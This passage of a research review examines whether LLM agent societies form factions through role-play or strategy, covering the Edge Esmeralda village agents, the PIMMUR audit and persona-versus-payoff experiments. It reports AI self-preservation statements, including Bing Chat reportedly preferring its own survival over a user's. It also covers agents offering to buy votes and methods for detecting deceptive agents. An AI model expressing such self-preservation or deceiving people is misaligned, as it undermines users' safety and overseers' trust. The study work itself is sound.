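The study's headline finding is that no viral subject began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this would often happen by chance. Only four of the six founding accounts had a timing classification, and 15.3% of all classified agents counted as autonomous. Four classified agents picked at random would include no autonomous agent about 51% of the time.

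The 15.3% is therefore best understood as the share of fairly active agents that posted on a regular schedule. It is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that were autonomous, since an agent can choose its own words at irregular times, and an owner can dictate a message for an agent to post on schedule. Ning Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test the method. Researchers could easily create some by running their own agents on Moltbook and giving orders to a randomly chosen group of them, then check whether the method identified those agents.

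### A village of agents with known owners

Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village held in Healdsburg, California, in June 2026, avoided some of these problems because each participant had a personal agent linked to a verified identity. Hundreds of people live and work together in the village for up to four weeks. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' account, reports that 239 agents took part. The agents recommended events, registered their owners for them and negotiated introductions with other agents.

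A resident called Oshyan built the agents a public forum, Agent Commons, where they wrote 469 posts, introduced themselves and worked on a "living constitution". Before the event, the organisers had announced in Edge Esmeralda (2026) that they wanted to see whether agents could help a community deliberate and govern itself. A constitution fits that aim so well that a person may have suggested it, although Huxiu, a Chinese news site, describes it as spontaneous in *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026). The organisers' account doesn't describe anyone enforcing the constitution, so it is better evidence that agents can draft rules together than that they will obey them.

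Some agents' identities were unclear even when their owners were known. Huxiu reports that on 13 June two apparent agents, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, replied one after the other to a proposal, but both replies came from the same account. In a forum with only 469 posts, a few accounts like that could make one agent's opinion look like a group's.

Agents on the forum also argued over interests. On 18 June, one called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions and distributing them for profit. Others objected that this would turn community conversations into a production line for content, and the two sides argued for several rounds. This dispute was closer to politics than a manifesto is, because the proposal offered a possible gain and affected the other agents' work. It would have become factional if the same agents had then taken the same side in unrelated disputes. Since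 the owners are known, researchers could ask them whether they had told their agents to object.

In another project, residents created 82 "Sims", agents with written values and a style of speaking, to divide $10,000 of real money among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, every Sim estimated how much value each proposal would gain from different amounts of funding, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The money went to projects such as 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a study of trauma. The owners did not approve the final allocations, though one said their Sim had voted much as they would have.

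The Sims had more effect on the world than Moltbook's prophets are known to have had, but the organisers gave them that power. Each Sim evaluated the proposals independently, so they had no chance to bargain or form a voting bloc. Letting Sims talk before each round would be a good way to test whether they form coalitions. If they sought advantage for their owners, Sims whose owners had submitted proposals should begin to trade support for those proposals, and they should stop if the organisers barred those owners from receiving money.

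## Role-play or strategy

The test proposed for the Sims would change what the agents' owners stand to gain and keep the rest of the experiment the same. Most reports of agent groups lack such a test, so their records fit two explanations. The agents may be continuing a familiar story about groups, or they may be pursuing an advantage, even if they do so while playing a character.

### The case for role-play

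Shanahan and colleagues argue that no fixed character stands behind what an agent writes. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a language model usually doesn't commit to an object at the start, as a person would. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that also fits. In their account, the model holds a range of possible characters, which narrows as the text grows. An agent that boasts of a secret ally may not have committed to a particular one either, and could name different allies if someone generated its reply twice from the same point.

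On this account, a faction is a story that several agents are continuing. One agent posts a call to unite, the harness copies the post into other agents' prompts, and each model writes what would come next in the story. This explains behaviour that is hard to explain by payoffs, such as TerraLingua agents writing manifestos when they could have been looking for food.

The argument also applies to advantage. Energy and credits matter to the character, but the model loses nothing when the character dies. Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Shanahan and colleagues point out that human writing is full of characters who want to live, so a model that continues human-like dialogue will often express that wish. If an agent's wish to survive is part of its role, then it is also role-playing hunger when it robs its neighbour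 for food.

### The case for strategy

Playing a part well can require strategy. A model that plays a shrewd merchant has to keep track of prices, and a model that plays a chess master has to find good moves. On this view, an agent is strategic if, when its incentives change, its choices shift in the direction those incentives favor, regardless of which texts it learned this from. Economists often judge firms by the same standard, without asking what the managers feel.

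Shanahan and colleagues accept part of this, writing that once role-play has real effects, the distinction between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays such an agent "starts to look a little moot". Their example of twenty questions is also weaker evidence about agents with a memory because, as they note, an agent could commit to its chosen object by writing it in a hidden monologue. Many agents in simulated societies have a similar record, because the harness stores their plans and promises and puts them back into later prompts.

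They also suggest that fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters. But it does not necessarily remove the script. They cite an experiment in which some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

The two accounts overlap, since a model could learn strategy from stories and then use it. Their predictions differ only when the story and the payoffs favor different actions, for example when loyalty is in character but lowers the agent's payoff.

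### The PIMMUR audit

A story can also reach the agents through the experiment itself. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), in its version of September 2026, examines how often this happens. The researchers coded 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six criteria, whose initials form the name:

| Criterion | What it requires | All studies that met it | Open-ended societies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
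| Profile | Agents have personas, such as a background, a personality or a role | 85.4% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents keep a record from round to round | 83.5% | 100% |
| Minimal-Control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out the experiment from its prompt | 37.7% | 87.5% |
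| Realism | The researchers compare the result with human data | 36.1% | 0% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six. The percentages exclude studies whose papers lacked the necessary details. The researchers treat these percentages as upper limits, because missing details are more likely to hide a failure than a success.

To test unawareness, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to name the phenomenon under study. A study failed the criterion if at least three models recognised the experiment. The models did so in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in an earlier pilot on 39 papers. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve, though the two figures come from different sets of papers.

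A model that can name an experiment when asked may not have been thinking of it while it acted. The question was also leading, since it asked whether the instructions replicated a social experiment. The 65.2% therefore measures how often recognition could have affected the agents, not how often it did.

The same six models judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the result. On average, they flagged 50.6% of prompts, ranging from 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.49, ranging from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. The models often counted personality traits as steering, although they were instructed to accept personas, so the true share of steering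 prompts may be lower than 50.6%. The researchers rate their confidence in this finding as moderate.

### Why open-ended societies score differently

The last column of the table covers ten studies of persistent societies, such as Smallville and Moltbook, that researchers ran without a single phenomenon in mind. The percentages imply that only eight of the ten had prompts that could be coded. Three of those eight avoided steering and seven hid their purpose. None of the studies that could be coded for realism had checked its results against human data.

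The high score for unawareness probably follows from how the researchers defined the category. A prompt that describes a village and its inhabitants contains no hypothesis for a model to identify. If these studies had hidden their purpose only as often as the average study, the chance of at least seven of the eight passing would have been below 1%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The lack of human data has a similar explanation, since researchers who are not looking for a particular behaviour have no obvious human dataset to compare it with. The steering score is close to the average of 46.7%, which would be between three and four of the eight studies. The judges' habit of flagging personality traits may also have lowered the steering score, because all the open-ended studies used personas.

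A study can contain familiar stories even when its purpose is hidden. The description of the arson tool in Emergence World, which mentions revenge and chaos, resembles a great deal of fiction but no known experiment. An open-ended society can therefore pass the unawareness test while its agents act out a story from beginning to end.

### Friends and enemies

The PIMMUR researchers also repeated five published experiments, chosen from those with publicly released, complete code that had failed the criterion for steering or for unawareness. Because of this selection, the results cannot show how many findings in the field would survive. In one experiment on fake news, the original prompt told agents that people show confirmation bias and instructed the agents to do the same. Deleting that instruction cut the share of agents that ended up believing the news from 56% to 33%.

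The replication most relevant to factions tested structural balance, the tendency to befriend a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy. It used three agents running on Llama 3 70B, and every agent started with a friendly or hostile opinion of each of the other two. These six opinions allow 64 starting states, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

In the original design, an agent's prompt included its opinion of each of the other two agents and what one of them thought of the other. The agent then had to say whether its new opinion would be "negative or positive". These runs ended in balance 60.7% of the time. In the revised design, the agents had names and personalities and had to infer the others' relationships from conversation. They described their opinions in their own words, and a program classified the descriptions as positive or negative. With this design, 34.4% of runs ended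 in balance.

The agents' written reasoning also changed. With the original prompts, they often cited social balance theory. With the revised prompts, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically noted the tension and kept both friendships.

This is some of the best evidence for the role-play account. A quarrel between two agents divides a group only if others take sides, and these agents did so much more often when the prompt read like a textbook exercise. But the revision changed several things at once. When the researchers introduced the changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference. They report a fall of 14 percentage points for personalities and 26 for unawareness. The total fall was only 26 points, so these figures are probably cumulative, which would mean that hiding the purpose accounted for about 12 points. Hiding the relationships also removed information,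 and an agent that doesn't know about a quarrel can't take sides in it.

The remaining balance may not come from taking sides either. Suppose a triad counts as balanced only if all six opinions fit together. If each agent formed a friendly opinion 84% of the time, regardless of third parties, all six opinions would be friendly in 0.84⁶, or about 35%, of triads, and those triads would count as balanced.

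### Popularity in a growing network

Another of the original results held up. In a 2023 experiment by De Marzo and others, agents joined a network one at a time and picked friends from a list that showed how many friends each agent had. A few agents became far more popular than the rest, in a pattern close to a power law, where the number of agents with at least k friends is proportional to a negative power of k.

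The replication had 300 agents and hid the friend counts. Each newcomer talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and then chose up to three friends. Popularity was still very unequal. The power-law exponent was 1.90 with the original design and 2.13 with the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A few agents can therefore become much more popular than the rest without a popularity ranking or a prompt that hints at the theory.

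The test could have missed a moderate difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the exponents runs from −0.37 to 0.84. An agent that joins early also has more chances to be picked. Repeating the experiment with newcomers who choose friends at random would show how much of the inequality came from the agents' impressions of one another.

### Claims about people and claims about agents

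The audit targets studies that use agents to learn about people. The researchers state that their principles do not apply to studies of whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. A bloc of accounts on Moltbook could be a faction without resembling any human group, since the definition does not require it to. The 0% for realism is therefore not evidence against factions among agents.

Some of the other criteria also mean something different when the claim is about agents rather than people. A population of identical copies is a flaw in a simulation of people, but it may match a real service that runs thousands of copies of one model. A model that takes sides because it recognises balance theory is a poor substitute for a human participant, but it may also take sides in a real network where the relationships are equally plain. Steering is a problem for claims about people and claims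 about agents, because if agents are told to be loyal, the instruction is enough to explain their loyalty.

A match with human data can also hide large differences. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) put agents into the same network positions as the participants in an experiment on human cooperation. Neighbouring agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents matched people's cooperation as a group but not as individuals. A society of agents could likewise divide into groups of human-like size even if its members joined them for different reasons than people would.

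### Same payoffs, different story

One way to distinguish role-play from strategy is to change the story but keep the payoffs, which should make no difference to a strategic agent. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether a model's choices stay stable when the wording changes but the game does not. *The Story Shapes the Agent* applied the same idea to single agents. Del Giudice and colleagues applied it to groups in their label experiments, and the agents divided by label.

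Models also react to changes that have nothing to do with a story, so a change in behaviour is not automatically evidence for role-play. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They wrote the same persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

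Another of their results shows that the format could override the goal. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, the largest gap the game allows. It must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with the paragraph, although it was told to maximise its payoff in both cases.

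Neither the role-play account nor the strategic account predicts this, since a bullet list has no plot. A good experiment would therefore measure how much behaviour changes when only the format changes, and count only a larger change as an effect of the story. It would also need several models, since a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect of format.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a society of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who could see only their neighbours' posts. When the starting network linked slightly more agents of the same opinion, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. The starting network and the feed therefore changed how separate the two sides looked without changing what the agents wanted or believed.

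Some agent behaviour stays the same when the story around a game changes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers presented a public goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the agents' core behaviour. They concluded that the agents were responding to the strategic situation. But they ran the narrative version only once, compared with five times for the original, so the result is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

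### Same story, different payoffs

The opposite experiment keeps the story and changes the payoffs. In one version, described in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), researchers multiply every payoff by the same number, which leaves the best choice the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that behaviour changed anyway. Its possible explanations include that models rarely see payoffs smaller than 1 in text, and that they have learned a distorted version of how people respond to high stakes.

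Both strategic and role-playing agents could change their behaviour when payoffs are scaled. A strategic agent that sometimes makes mistakes should make fewer when more is at stake, while a role-playing agent may associate large sums with greed. Reversing the payoffs is more informative, because the action that had the highest payoff then has the lowest. The outcome must also be free to change, which it was not in *Artificial Leviathan*, where the rules favoured a single ruler.

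Showing models the payoffs can suggest a role. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios made models more self-interested. When the researchers removed the scenarios and left only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemma games, the models chose the selfish action in about 91% of cases, as game theory predicts. The models may have calculated that choice, but a bare table of payoffs also looks like a textbook problem whose standard answer is to defect. In the PIMMUR audit, models recognised the purpose of strategic games in 84% of cases, more than in any other category.

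Agents could instead learn the payoffs from experience. In a world like TerraLingua, researchers could make shared food more or less valuable without telling the agents. A strategic agent would adjust after a few meals, while an agent only following its prompt would have no reason to.

### Personas against payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) varied both the agents' personas and whether the agents saw explicit payoffs. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose once between a green action and its opposite. Half the conditions added a persona that described the role's motives. Half showed the agents a full table of payoffs, while the others left them to infer the incentives from a story.

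In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the green outcome was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the polluting outcome was. With personas, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see that it paid. Without personas, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium was as follows:

| Model | Polluting scenarios, payoffs shown | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown |
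|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives, and that the Qwen models follow payoffs once the personas are removed. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second holds only for the polluting scenarios. An agent that followed payoffs should also do well in the green scenarios when it can see the payoffs, yet the larger Qwen model fell from 96.1% to 16.6% in those scenarios.

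That fall looks worse than it is, because the group succeeds only if all four agents choose correctly. If each did so independently 64% of the time, the group would succeed about 17% of the time. But 64% is not much better than tossing a coin. The prompt without personas told agents only to act strategically, which may have given them a new role as hard-headed players who pick the selfish option whether or not it benefits them.

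The models in this experiment were small, and each game lasted one round. Personas might matter less in a lasting society, where agents could see the results of their choices and adjust, or they might matter more, since the harness would keep repeating them.

### Putting a price on loyalty

Both influences can be measured at once. Suppose an agent can support a member of its own group or an outsider. A standard model of choice gives the probability that it supports its own group as:

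P = 1/(1 + e^(−(s + λd)))

Here d is how many more points the agent earns by supporting its own group, and it is negative if the agent loses points by being loyal. λ measures how sensitive the agent is to payoffs, and s measures how much the story or label sways it toward loyalty. *Same Game, Different Story* suggests estimating a payoff sensitivity of this kind for each wording of a game. A purely strategic agent would have a positive λ and an s of 0. An agent that only followed the story would have a λ of 0 and would be equally loyal whatever the value of d.

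Most agents will probably fall in between. If s is 2 and λ is 0.5, an agent supports its own group 88% of the time when loyalty means giving up no points, half the time when it means giving up 4 and about 5% of the time when it means giving up 10. The agent is indifferent when loyalty means giving up s/λ points, which is 4 in this example. Researchers could compare this threshold between labels, models and wordings. It would also show how long a faction is likely to last once its members stop gaining points from it.

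A test for strategic coalitions should make the most profitable alliance different from the teams assigned in the story. Researchers could divide six agents into a red and a blue team of three, then offer the largest reward to any four agents that pool their votes. A strategic agent would look for partners on both teams, while a role-playing agent would keep trying to win with only its own team. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) provides a framework for such tests, in which every agent belongs to exactly one coalition and has preferences about which one to join. It also quotes a warning that experiments with only two or three agents are too small to study coalition formation.

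### Comparing reasons with actions

An agent's stated reasons are part of the text it generates, so they may be part of the role too. Its actions are a better guide, as Emergence World showed when agents offered to buy votes but did not carry out the offers. Researchers can still test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction. If an agent writes that it joined a revolt because the tax was emptying its stores, it should stay out of the revolt when the tax is low.

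Simulations allow an unusually direct version of this test. Researchers can save the whole society just before the agent decides whether to revolt, lower the tax in one copy and run both copies many times. If the agent revolts equally often in both, the tax was not its reason, even if the agent wrote that it was. Researchers could also keep the tax the same and remove a rousing speech from the agent's prompt to see whether the story caused the revolt.

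Shanahan and colleagues propose two checks for deception. If someone regenerates a model's response several times, a model that is making things up should give very different answers, while one with a settled view should give much the same answer. A model playing a deceiver should also tell different listeners different things, depending on what each already knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. To apply this second check to a faction, researchers could ask one member about its plans separately in front of an ally, a rival and a neutral stranger. An agent that tells the ally the truth, misleads the rival and then carries out the plan it described to the ally is acting strategically, even if it learned to do so from fiction.
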